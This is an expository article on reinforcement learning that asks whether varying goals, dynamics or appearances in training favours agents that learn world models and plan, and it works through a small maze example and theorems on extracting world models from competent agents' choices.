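# New goals, new dynamics or new appearances: which changes in training reward learned planning

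## Background: tasks, models, planning and three kinds of change

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program, by reward. The agent tries actions in an environment and learns to favour those that brought more reward. Researchers often vary the task between attempts, hoping the agent will learn something that carries over. What it learns depends on what they vary. Some changes may reward the agent for learning how its environment works and looking ahead before it acts. It can handle others by memorising answers, quickly inferring hidden conditions, or ignoring irrelevant details.

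Our example is a three-by-three maze, small enough to solve by hand. A mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and food lies in the bottom right corner. A wall stands between the food and the square to its left, so the mouse cannot walk straight along the bottom row. One shortest route takes four moves: right, up, right, down.

We can change the original maze in one respect at a time. If we move the food to the top left corner, the best route becomes up, up. If we leave the food where it was but move the wall from beside it to above it, the best route becomes right, right. If we only paint the walls green, everything looks different, but the original four-move route works as well as before.

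The kind of change used in training may determine whether a neural network learns to search internally for ways to reach goals, even though nobody designed it to. Such a network could find routes that its designers did not foresee, and according to one argument in AI safety, diverse tasks favour learned optimizers of this kind.

### The decision process

The standard description of a problem like the maze is the Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six parts, (S, A, T, R, p₀, γ). S is the set of states, here the nine squares, and A is the set of actions, here the four moves. T is the transition function, or dynamics, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the maze every transition probability is zero or one, and a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it is. R(s,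 a, s′) is the reward for a step, for example 1 for the step that reaches the food and ends the attempt, and 0 for any other. p₀ is the probability distribution of the starting state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse got there.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

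Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) ]

The first sum runs over possible next states and the second over the actions available there. With γ = 0.9, the starting square is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to a mouse that takes the shortest route, because three unrewarded steps come before the rewarded one. On the middle square of the bottom row, going up is worth 0.81. Going right, into the wall, is worth 0.729, because the mouse uses a step and stays where it is.

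Moving the food changed R, and moving the wall changed T. The paint changed none of the six parts, so representing it requires adding an observation function, which maps each state to what the agent sees.

### Stored answers and computed answers

An agent can use these quantities in two ways. In model-free control, as Jensen (2023) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, it stores values or a policy and does little computation when it acts. A model-free mouse might store 32 values, one for each of four moves on each of the eight squares without food. To choose a move, it looks up the four values for its current square and picks the move with the largest. After each move, the Q-learning method shifts the stored value of that move a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the best stored value on the next square.

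A model-based mouse instead stores estimates of T and R. When it has to choose, it runs candidate moves forward through the model, adds up the reward each would bring, and picks the best. This takes more computation. With four possible moves, there are 256 sequences of four moves and over a million of ten. Practical methods therefore look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value to estimate the reward after that, or follow a handful of promising paths to the end.

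Suppose that both mice have mastered the original maze when the wall shifts. On the middle square of the bottom row, the model-free mouse still has stored values of 0.81 for up and 0.729 for right. It goes up, although a step to the right would now reach the food and is worth 1. Only further experience will change the stored values. Once the model-based mouse finds out that the wall has moved, it has to correct two entries in its model, one for the passage that opened and one for the passage that closed. Its next calculation is then correct.

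Jensen simulated this trade-off on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent that searched a learned model needed fewer episodes (attempts from start to finish) than a Q-learning agent, but much more computing time for each. In another run, Jensen moved the goal at episode 40. The model-based agent adapted quickly, while an agent that relied on stored state values had no way to adapt. However, Jensen gave the model-based agent the new rewards, so the result shows the benefit of keeping reward and dynamics separate, but is little evidence of how well the agent would notice a change itself.

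Moerland and colleagues distinguish agents with a model from those without one by which states they can try actions from. A model lets an agent predict what would happen from any state, in any order, and return to the same state to try another action. Without one, the agent has to continue from wherever its last action took it.

### World models, planners and designers

"Planning" can broadly mean any computation that uses a model to produce a better policy. Here it means choosing an action by working out, at decision time, where candidate actions lead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning in this sense. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the agent does. These conditions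 exclude background planning, in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy. For example, a mouse that rehearsed routes while asleep but acted only from habit while awake would be doing only background planning.

Three claims about an agent are distinct but often confused: that it contains a world model, that it plans with the model, and that its designers built in the planner. An agent can contain a world model without planning with it, and it can plan with one even if its designers did not build in a planner.

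"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it more strictly as an approximation of the transition function with bounded error. In this sense, a world model has to predict where each move would take the mouse, not just represent which square it occupies.

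An agent can hold all that information without ever looking ahead. For example, a mouse could have a table that lists the best first move for every pair of mouse position and food location, 72 entries in all. Anyone with the table could reconstruct the walls by checking, for each pair of neighbouring squares, whether the listed move goes straight across when the mouse is on one and the food is on the other. So the table contains a world model in the strict sense. But the mouse only looks up an entry, so by the three conditions above it does not plan.

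*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction between roles. A world model is descriptive because it concerns what follows from what, while a planner is normative because it selects actions for an objective. The paper argues that this distinction is useful in practice because someone who treats model and planner as one thing cannot tell whether a bad decision came from wrong dynamics, a wrong objective or a poor search.

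It is harder to establish whether an agent plans, and researchers disagree about what should count as evidence. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed judging whether an agent plans by its behaviour. They trained a network made of standard components, with no explicit model or search routine, on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They looked for three marks of a planner: success on unfamiliar layouts, learning from little data, and better results with extra computation time. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network because of its internal workings if it imitated a planning process almost perfectly.

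Bush and colleagues reply that other mechanisms might produce planning-like behaviour in the same puzzles, so they look inside the network. This is the better way to test which tasks produce planning, because an agent can pass a behavioural test without planning. The mouse with 72 entries would pass such a test on every food location in its maze but fail as soon as a wall moved.

The third claim is about engineering. Bush and colleagues sort agents by how much of the planner people supplied. AlphaZero, a program for board games, is given the rules and a handcrafted search algorithm. MuZero learns a model instead of being given the rules, but its search is still handcrafted. The Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues was given neither a model nor a search algorithm. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that a network trained to play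 Sokoban has weights that encode how each action changes a position. They describe these weights as part of a learned transition model.

The term "model-free" can therefore mislead. It means that nobody supplied a model or a training signal for one, but the trained network may still contain a model. Learned planning is planning that a network acquires through training and that its designers did not build in. Even if planning would help on a set of tasks, training on them may not produce a planner, so a claim that it does needs separate evidence.

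### Variation as a distribution over decision processes

To describe training on varied tasks, researchers add a context to the Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a contextual Markov decision process as a family of tasks. A context c, drawn from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode, selects one task and stays fixed until the episode ends. The context may be a random seed, a list of physical parameters or the name of a goal. Training on varied tasks means seeking one policy with a high average return over p(c).

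The three kinds of change then differ in what depends on c:

- **Goal variation**: only the reward does, so the family has rewards R(s, a, s′; c) and a single T. All its members share what Richens and colleagues call a controlled Markov process, which is a decision process without a reward function or discount factor.
- **Dynamics variation**: only the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a; c) do. An action that led to one place under one context may lead elsewhere under another.
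- **Appearance variation**: only the observation function does, so the same state produces different inputs. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) gives the colour of an object and the angle of a camera as examples.

The starting state can also vary, which makes the changes harder to classify. Some papers use other names for these changes. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" when only the reward changes between training and testing, and "dynamics generalisation" when only the transition function does. *Explore-Go* (2024) treats multi-goal learning, where the reward varies, as a special case of the contextual process. Another special case is the transfer of robots from simulation to reality, where dynamics, images or both vary.

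Whether a moved wall changes the state or the dynamics depends on what the state includes. If the state is just the mouse's square, moving a wall changes T. If the state also includes a map of the walls, the same rule covers every maze (a move succeeds unless a wall blocks it), and moving a wall only changes the starting state. Kirk and colleagues classify this second way, so their survey lists new layouts under state variation. Here, a moved wall counts as dynamics variation, even when the wall is visible, because it changes where the same move from the same square leads, and an agent that plans a route must account for that.

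Benchmarks seldom isolate one kind of change. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen games that generate their own levels. In one of them, a mouse looks for cheese in a randomly generated maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. Across the suite, level generation also selects images and backgrounds, and generally places objects at random among the valid locations. A new level can therefore change the walls, the goal position and the colours at once. The simpler gridworld that Guez and colleagues used places the agent, the goal and the obstacles in new positions in every episode. If a network trained on such levels learns to plan, we cannot tell from that result alone whether the moving goals, the moving walls or the combination was responsible.

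In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 34 of the 55 environments mixed several kinds of variation. Ten varied only the observations, nine only the state, and one only the dynamics. None varied only the reward. Meta-World, a suite of robot manipulation tasks, varies reward and state together. Convenience explains part of the pattern, since redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward adds another difficulty, because the designer usually has to find a way to tell the agent which goal is in force.

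### Signalled and hidden change

Whether the agent is told about a change matters as much as what changes. A change is signalled if the agent can read it from its input, and hidden if the agent must infer it from experience. In a contextual process, the context is part of the observation in the first case and absent from it in the second. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that the starting state fully determines which task the agent faces, so the change is signalled. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) addresses the hidden case, where the context is a fixed parameter that the agent cannot observe and that sets both dynamics and rewards. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device, so the site must infer each visitor's type.

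In one version of the maze, the wall is beside the food in half of the episodes and above it in the other half. A mouse that can see the wall needs four moves in the first case and two in the second. If the wall is invisible, a sensible mouse walks along the bottom row and tries to step straight onto the food. This takes two moves if it succeeds, and five if it bumps into the wall and has to go round. On average, it needs half a move more than a mouse that can see the wall. It must also remember the bump, since the square it stands on looks the same before and after.

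Zhu's formulation makes this need explicit by writing the policy as π(a | h, g), where h is the history of observations and actions and g is the task. Even an agent that observes the full physical state can benefit from the history, because past transitions help identify the dynamics. The agent receives the task as an input but has to infer what it needs to know about the environment.

A goal can be hidden from the agent, as when food moves without any sign of where it went, and dynamics can be visible, as when a robot receives a reading of the friction under its wheels. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a comparison by Benjamins and colleagues in which some agents received the context as part of their observations and others trained on the same kind of distribution without seeing it. In an example from Kirk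 and colleagues, a self-driving car knows its destination, which sets the reward. Road surfaces change the dynamics and weather changes the images, and the car may have to infer some of this from what it observes.

Still, researchers usually tell the agent its goal but leave it to discover the dynamics. Comparing new goals with new dynamics in this way varies both the kind of change and whether the agent is told about it, so either may explain a difference in what the agents learn.

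## What each kind of change does to the best policy

Rewards and dynamics enter the value of a policy in different ways, and a line of algebra is enough to see how. Fix a policy and number the states. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that an agent following this policy moves from one state to another. Let R list the reward that the agent can expect on its next step from each state, and let V list the values of the states. The Bellman equation becomes V = R + γPV, and solving for V gives

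V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, in which the powers of P give the agent's likely position after one step, two steps and so on. Each entry of the inverse is therefore a discounted count of future visits to one state from another. (Some agents store this table, the successor representation, instead of a model.)

For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, V is linear in R, so the value under the average of two reward functions is the average of the two values. But V depends on every power of P, so it is not linear in P.

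### Goals that change without a signal

If the goal varies between attempts and the agent has no memory and cannot observe the current goal, it must use one policy for all the goals. A policy's value V is linear in the reward R, so its average value over the goals equals its value on a single task with the average reward. The best policy for that task is therefore the best on average over the goals.

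Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* while studying programs that watch an expert and try to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. Such a program usually ends up with a probability distribution over reward functions, but must still choose how to act. In *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018) applied the result to an agent that faces a series of tasks drawn from a distribution. They added that randomising cannot help a memoryless agent here, because the averaged task is a Markov decision process and so has an optimal policy that never randomises.

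For example, suppose the food in the three-by-three maze never runs out, so the attempt continues after the mouse reaches it, and the mouse earns 1 for every step that ends on the food square. In half of the attempts the food is in the top left corner, two moves away, and in the other half it is in the bottom right corner, four moves away. The best memoryless mouse goes to the nearer corner and stays there, so it never eats in half of the attempts. Training on this mixture rewards the same behaviour as training on the averaged task, a single fixed task with half a portion in each corner, so the variation gives the mouse no extra reason to learn a model or to plan.

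The mouse may lose a lot by not knowing the goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a single choice among several actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 in only one of the possible tasks. With ten equally likely tasks, an informed agent always earns 1, while the averaged policy earns 0.1 on average. They proved that if rewards are never negative, the averaged policy earns at least the optimal value of any one task multiplied by that task's probability, which is 0.1 in this example. An agent with memory can often do better by trying one place and then another.

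The averaging result requires that only the reward changes, and a goal that ends the attempt breaks this condition. The agent never leaves such a goal once it reaches it, so moving the goal also changes the transitions. Abel and colleagues tested this case in a grid with twelve corridors leading out from the centre and a goal at the end of one of them. The policy for the averaged task took the agent down one corridor, so on average it would find the goal in one attempt out of twelve. After 60 steps, an agent that moved at random had done better. In another grid, where the goal stayed in place and only the positions of low-reward "lava" squares varied, the policy for the averaged task beat random movement, as the theory predicts.

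### Why dynamics do not average

For changing dynamics, we return to the maze with the invisible wall, where food ends the attempt. The mouse stands on the middle square of the bottom row. The wall is now beside the food in 60% of attempts. In the other 40%, it is above the food and blocks the detour (up, right, down).

Averaging the two sets of transitions gives a maze in which each push to the right succeeds with probability 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the value v of pushing right until it works satisfies v = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.87. The detour is worth about 0.76 in this maze, so a mouse that planned with the averaged model would keep pushing right.

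In the real mazes, however, the wall stays the same between pushes. If the first push fails, so will all the others, so always pushing right is worth only 0.4. Always taking the detour is worth 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49. In the averaged model, pushing is worth more than twice as much as it really is, which led to the worse choice. A memoryless mouse can do better than either policy by tossing a coin between right and up whenever it is on that square, which is worth about 0.64. Randomising is therefore useful here, although it gains nothing when only rewards vary. A mouse that can remember one bump does best, getting about 0.84 by pushing once and taking the detour if that fails.

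Operations researchers meet the same problem in medicine. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton looked for a single treatment policy for blood pressure and cholesterol when published models of cardiovascular risk disagree. They showed that finding the best single policy for several sets of transition probabilities and rewards is at least NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) describe averaging the transitions as the simplest approximation. They also point out that an agent's present state is evidence about which dynamics it faces. A mouse still on the middle square after a push has almost certainly met a wall, but the averaged model gives the next push the same chance of success as the first.

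Hidden dynamics therefore reward memory and inference, but not necessarily planning. The mouse that remembers a bump needs only two stored routes and a rule for switching between them.

A change of appearance alters neither R nor P, so every state keeps its value and its best move. The agent's perceptual encoder, which turns an image into a state, has more to learn, but the policy that acts on the state does not. This assumes the agent can still tell the squares apart. If new paint makes two squares look identical, the image no longer shows the full state, and the agent may need memory to know where it is.

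### Counting what an agent must store

If the agent can see which goal or which walls it faces, it can follow the best policy for each case instead of compromising between them, provided it can store or compute that many policies. A larger maze shows how much storage this takes.

An agent on a 10 by 10 grid has four possible moves. Storing one move takes 2 bits, so a table with the best move for every square takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. That is enough for one goal, such as reaching food on a particular square. If the food can be on any of the 100 squares, and the agent keeps a separate table for each, it needs 100 × 200 = 20,000 bits.

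A map of the walls is much smaller. The ten rows and ten columns each have nine borders between neighbouring squares, which makes 180 borders, and one bit per border records whether there is a wall. With those 180 bits and a search procedure, the agent can find the best move from any square to any goal. For example, it can label the food square 0, the squares one move away 1, those two moves away 2, and so on until it reaches its own position, then step to a neighbour with a lower label. The procedure takes some storage too, but the agent needs only one copy, however many goals there are.

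For one goal, the map saves almost no space, because it takes 180 bits plus a search procedure, while the table takes 200 bits and needs no search. For 100 goals, the tables take over a hundred times as much space as the map. So if storage is what matters, varied, visible goals in a fixed maze favour an agent that learns the map.

If the walls can be anywhere, there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible maps, or about 10⁵⁴. Even if the food never moved, no physical memory could hold a 200-bit table for each map, so the agent has to compute its move from the walls. If it can see all the walls, it only has to store the procedure for doing this, because its input already contains the map. Varying the goal in a fixed maze thus favours storing facts about that maze, while varying visible walls favours a method that works in any maze.

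When the dynamics vary, the number of possible worlds also matters. If the only change is that the controls are sometimes reversed, there are two worlds, and two tables totalling 400 bits are enough once the agent knows which world it is in.

Repainting does not change these figures. With ten colour schemes, the encoder has to recognise each square in all ten, but the policy for one goal still takes 200 bits.

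### What one policy reveals about its world

Even a table for a single goal contains information about the world, because the best moves depend on where they lead. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They considered worlds with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning the optimal policy for any non-constant reward function on states then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits.

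The proof groups all possible worlds by which policy is best in each. With n states and m actions available in each state, there are mⁿ policies that pick one definite action in every state. If each policy is best in an equal share of the worlds, learning the best policy narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which gives the observer n log₂ m bits of information. For example, with two rooms and two levers in each room, there are four policies, each best in a quarter of the worlds, so the observer gains 2 bits.

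To show that the shares are equal, Harwood and colleagues take any two policies and swap the effects of their actions wherever the policies disagree. If one policy pulls the left lever in a room and the other pulls the right, they swap what the levers do. The second policy now moves the agent exactly as the first did. So every world where the first policy is best has a counterpart where the second is best, and the swap preserves volume in the space of worlds.

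The proof also has to rule out ties, since the shares would otherwise overlap. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so the policies either tie in every world or tie only on a set of worlds with no volume. The first case is impossible because there is always a world where their values differ. In that world, the first policy's action in one state where the policies disagree leads straight to the state with the highest reward, while every other action in any state leads to a random state.

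The total of 200 bits equals the size of the table for one goal in the ten-by-ten grid because, under total ignorance, every possible table is equally likely, so none of its bits is redundant, and the world determines them all. But the theorem does not apply to the grid. An observer who already knows how the moves work is uncertain only about the walls, so no policy could supply more than 180 bits. Mazes also tend to have several equally short routes, and their transition probabilities are all zero or one, which puts them in the zero-volume set that the proof excludes.

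Two hundred bits are also far too few to specify a full model. A general world with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 independent transition probabilities, each anywhere from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues proved that policies for many goals can reveal more.

The information does not imply planning either. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent holds it, and their result covers an agent that cares only about the reward after its next step, provided that it might start in any state. Such an agent has no reason to look further ahead, yet its policy carries just as many bits. The proof also assumes an optimal policy without memory or randomness, so it does not yet establish how much information a good but suboptimal agent must have.

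### Where the storage argument is weak

The figure of 20,000 bits for a hundred goals is an upper limit because tables can be compressed, which route-finding software relies on. *Energy-Efficient Path Planning with Multi-Location Object Pickup for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes compressed path databases, which store the first move from every start to every destination on a map. The software orders the destinations so that neighbours tend to be listed together, then replaces each run of identical moves with a single entry. In a small example, seven destinations reduce to two runs. This works because nearby destinations usually share the first part of the route from a given start. *SPLZ* (2014), a paper on another compression method for shortest paths, calls this regularity path coherence.

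If each of the 100 rows in our table were stored as ten runs, with 7 bits for where each run begins and 2 bits for its move, the table would take 9,000 bits. That is less than half the original size but still fifty times the size of the map. An agent can therefore save a lot of space without planning. To get down to the map's 180 bits, it would have to recompute the moves by search whenever it needed them.

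A map also saves storage, but finding the best action from it takes more time. In the small grid, the search covers at most 100 squares, but other problems have short rules and no quick way to find the best action. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs decision processes whose transitions and rewards are easy to compute but whose optimal policy is NP-complete to find. An agent with a perfect model of such a process may still be unable to find the best action in time.

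Even when the goal never changes, either the model or the stored policy can be the more compact of the two. The model is far more compact in a world that Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) built in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step shifts the digits one place to the left, and the reward depends mainly on whether the first digit is a 1. The agent can in effect flip one distant digit, which affects its reward only many steps later. At most three straight-line segments describe the effect of each action. With γ = 0.9, however, the optimal policy switches back and forth between the actions over 2,048 segments, and that number doubles with each extra step of effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Even a policy that earns 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of segments that grows exponentially with the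 horizon.

Dong and colleagues note that the opposite can happen too. Part of the world may be very hard to predict but have no effect on reward. A mouse in a maze beside a busy road can find its food without a model of the traffic, and a complete world model would be much larger than the policy.

Varied goals reward planning only when reaching them takes several steps that depend on one another. Looking ahead doesn't help in a one-step problem. If each of ten buttons releases a different food, an agent can get any food it wants by using a list of which button releases which food. The list is a complete model of the buttons, but using it takes no more work than looking up a stored answer.

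The most important gap is between the shortest solution and the one that training finds. Training adjusts a network's weights in small gradient steps that improve its performance, and these steps need not lead to the shortest solution. A network with a million weights has ample room for 20,000 bits, so lack of space alone will not force it to replace a hundred tables with a map. A map also lets the agent use what it learns about a wall on the way to one goal to reach the others, but experiments are needed to find out whether training exploits this.

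With 2¹⁸⁰ possible mazes, a complete table is no longer an option, but a mouse can still find the food without planning. If it keeps one paw on the wall, it will eventually reach the food in any maze without loops, and it needs to remember only which way it is facing. Its route may be much longer than necessary, so varied mazes reward planning more when the task penalises extra steps more heavily.

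## Varying goals in a fixed world: when a model must be learned

The storage argument for learning a map when goals vary doesn't apply to an agent with plenty of memory. Richens and colleagues proved the stronger result that any agent that does well enough on enough multi-step goals in a fixed world must contain a world model in the strict sense, whatever its design or training. This challenges Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

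Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify. The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns predictions, and it bounds the error in every transition probability.

### Goals and competence

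The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must observe the full state. The world must also be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The three-by-three maze meets these conditions as long as reaching the food does not end the attempt.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and a time (now, the next step or eventually). A sequential goal is a list of simple goals that the agent must meet in order, and its depth is the length of the list. An agent meets an either-or goal by completing any one of several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, and try the repair if engineers are hard to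 find. A competent robot's choice therefore shows an observer which course is more likely to succeed.

Two numbers, n and δ, describe how competent the agent is. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, but nothing else about how the agent chooses its actions.

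### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a sticky door replaces the wall beside the food. When the mouse pushes right from the middle square of the bottom row, it gets through with probability P and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who wants to find P can give the mouse an either-or goal about its next ten pushes:

- move up first, and then get through at most k times, or
- move left first, and then get through more than k times.

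The first move only signals which option the mouse has chosen. After each success the mouse has to walk back to the door, but it has unlimited time and can always get there, so only the pushes affect its chances. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution.

If P is 0.3, the probability of at most two successes in ten pushes is 0.38, and the probability of at most three is 0.65. A perfect mouse therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The observer raises k until the mouse switches, then divides that k by the number of pushes to get 3/10 = 0.3.

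An imperfect mouse may switch slightly off the right point, but it can choose the less likely option only if that option is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. With δ = 0.1, it must still switch at 3. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

More pushes give a better estimate, because the spread in the number of successes grows only with the square root of the number of pushes. They also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing, the other for the result. With the first move, m pushes make a goal of depth 2m + 1. From this, Richens and colleagues derive a limit on the error of the estimate P̂ for an agent that can handle goals of depth n:

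|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.05 at depth 200. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it does at least that well on goals about 1,800 deep, its policy still determines P to within about 0.05.

The bound is less informative for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 50, the error can be 0.02, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as three times as likely as it is. If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. Every move in the original maze is deterministic, so goals about a single push are enough to locate every wall.

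The observer can repeat the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state to rebuild the whole transition function from the agent's choices. The agent must be competent only at the goals the procedure uses, which are a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth.

### Goals for the next step

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it must meet every goal at the next step. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. For example, a mouse that wants cheese should pull the left of two levers whether the left one works 90% of the time and the right one 80%, or the left one 2% and the right one 1%.

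In the proof's example, all actions in a given state have the same effects, so every action is optimal for every next-step goal, whatever those effects are. An optimal policy for such goals is therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

This is consistent with Harwood and colleagues' finding that the policy of an agent concerned only with its next step still carries information about the world. Learning that the left lever is better rules out half of the possible pairs of probabilities, but either probability could still be anything between 0 and 1. The list of ten food buttons in the previous section was a complete model only because each button was known to release one food every time.

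Goals that involve repeated pushes allow a more precise estimate of the probability P. A goal about one push shows only whether P is above or below one half, while goals about ten pushes narrow it to within a few tenths.

### Tests on trained agents

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Their agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used it to plan. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices.

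Agents with more data could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. With goals of depth 50, the error was 0.157 for the agents with the least data and 0.034 for those with the most.

Every agent failed some goals completely, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

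Asking about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For agents with 10,000 steps of data, it levelled off at 0.031. These agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered the agents' own models, including their mistakes.

But the researchers built models into these agents. The experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from behaviour, but it is no evidence that training on varied goals creates one.

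Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide better evidence, because they studied agents that learn values for many goals without a built-in model. Their method uses the stored values instead of the choices. For each state s, action a and goal g, accurate values satisfy the Bellman equation, now with a separate reward for each goal:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g) ]

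For an observer who knows the values and the rewards, the only unknowns here are the transition probabilities, and each goal gives one equation for them. If the results of actions are uncertain, the observer generally needs as many independent goals as there are states.

If every action has one certain result, the observer only has to find the state whose value fits, and a single goal can be enough if it gives every state a different value. Food in the bottom right corner of the original maze does not, since the middle square and the top right corner are both two moves away. Values for food in the bottom left corner would distinguish these two squares, because the middle square is two moves away and the top right corner is four.

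In a grid of four connected rooms where every move worked as intended, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from agents trained on one goal. They used four goals when wind could blow the agent off course and 20 when it could be teleported. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models. However, the method needs access to the agent's internals because it uses the agent's value estimates, which contain more information than its choices.

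In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a model-free agent on Crafter, a survival game. They changed one detail of a game state at a time and observed how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. The estimates reflected the conditions for collecting a diamond and the effect of food and water on health. They call this an implicit world model, but it is not a world model in the strict sense, because an agent can learn that food is valuable without being able to predict what state any action will lead to.

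### Random choices and average scores

The original theorem excludes agents that randomise, although many trained networks do. This matters because an agent could choose its first move by tossing a coin. In the sticky-door goals, one option or the other always comes true if the mouse keeps pushing, so a mouse that tosses a coin succeeds half the time whatever P is. Even compared with a mouse that always succeeds, its failure rate is at most 0.5, though it has no information about the door.

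If δ is below one half, this strategy no longer works. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that the agent must then favour the likelier option whenever the difference is large enough. With δ = 0.2, it must do so once that option's probability exceeds 0.625. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. The estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent, but its error still shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the error bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent.

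The original theorem also requires competence at every goal, which the agents in the experiment lacked. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret over the goals the observer uses, and allows random choices. Regret here is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. If the better option has a 90% chance of success, an agent that always picks the other succeeds 10% of the time, which is a regret of 0.89. If the better option has a 51% chance, always picking the other gives a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore get the clear choices right, but may get close ones wrong. As the number of attempts grows, close choices make up a smaller share, so the observer can estimate P more precisely from the agent's choices.

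Averaging weakens the conclusion in one respect. Nayebi's bound on the average error has one part that shrinks with more attempts and another, proportional to the average regret, that doesn't shrink. If the average regret is 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.1, however deep the goals are. In the original theorem, deeper goals can make up for any failure rate below 1, because the agent must show some competence at every goal. An agent judged by its average can be badly wrong about a few transitions if it does well on the rest.

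### Worlds the agent cannot fully see

Cifuentes extended the result for randomising agents to worlds in which the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. Suppose the mouse is blind and cannot tell one square from another, but the goals still refer to real squares. If it wanders at random with unlimited time, it will eventually make all ten pushes at the door, and its chance of success again depends only on P and its first move. So a blind mouse that meets the competence condition must have information about the door, even though it cannot locate the door. The mouse may also achieve its goal without knowing it.

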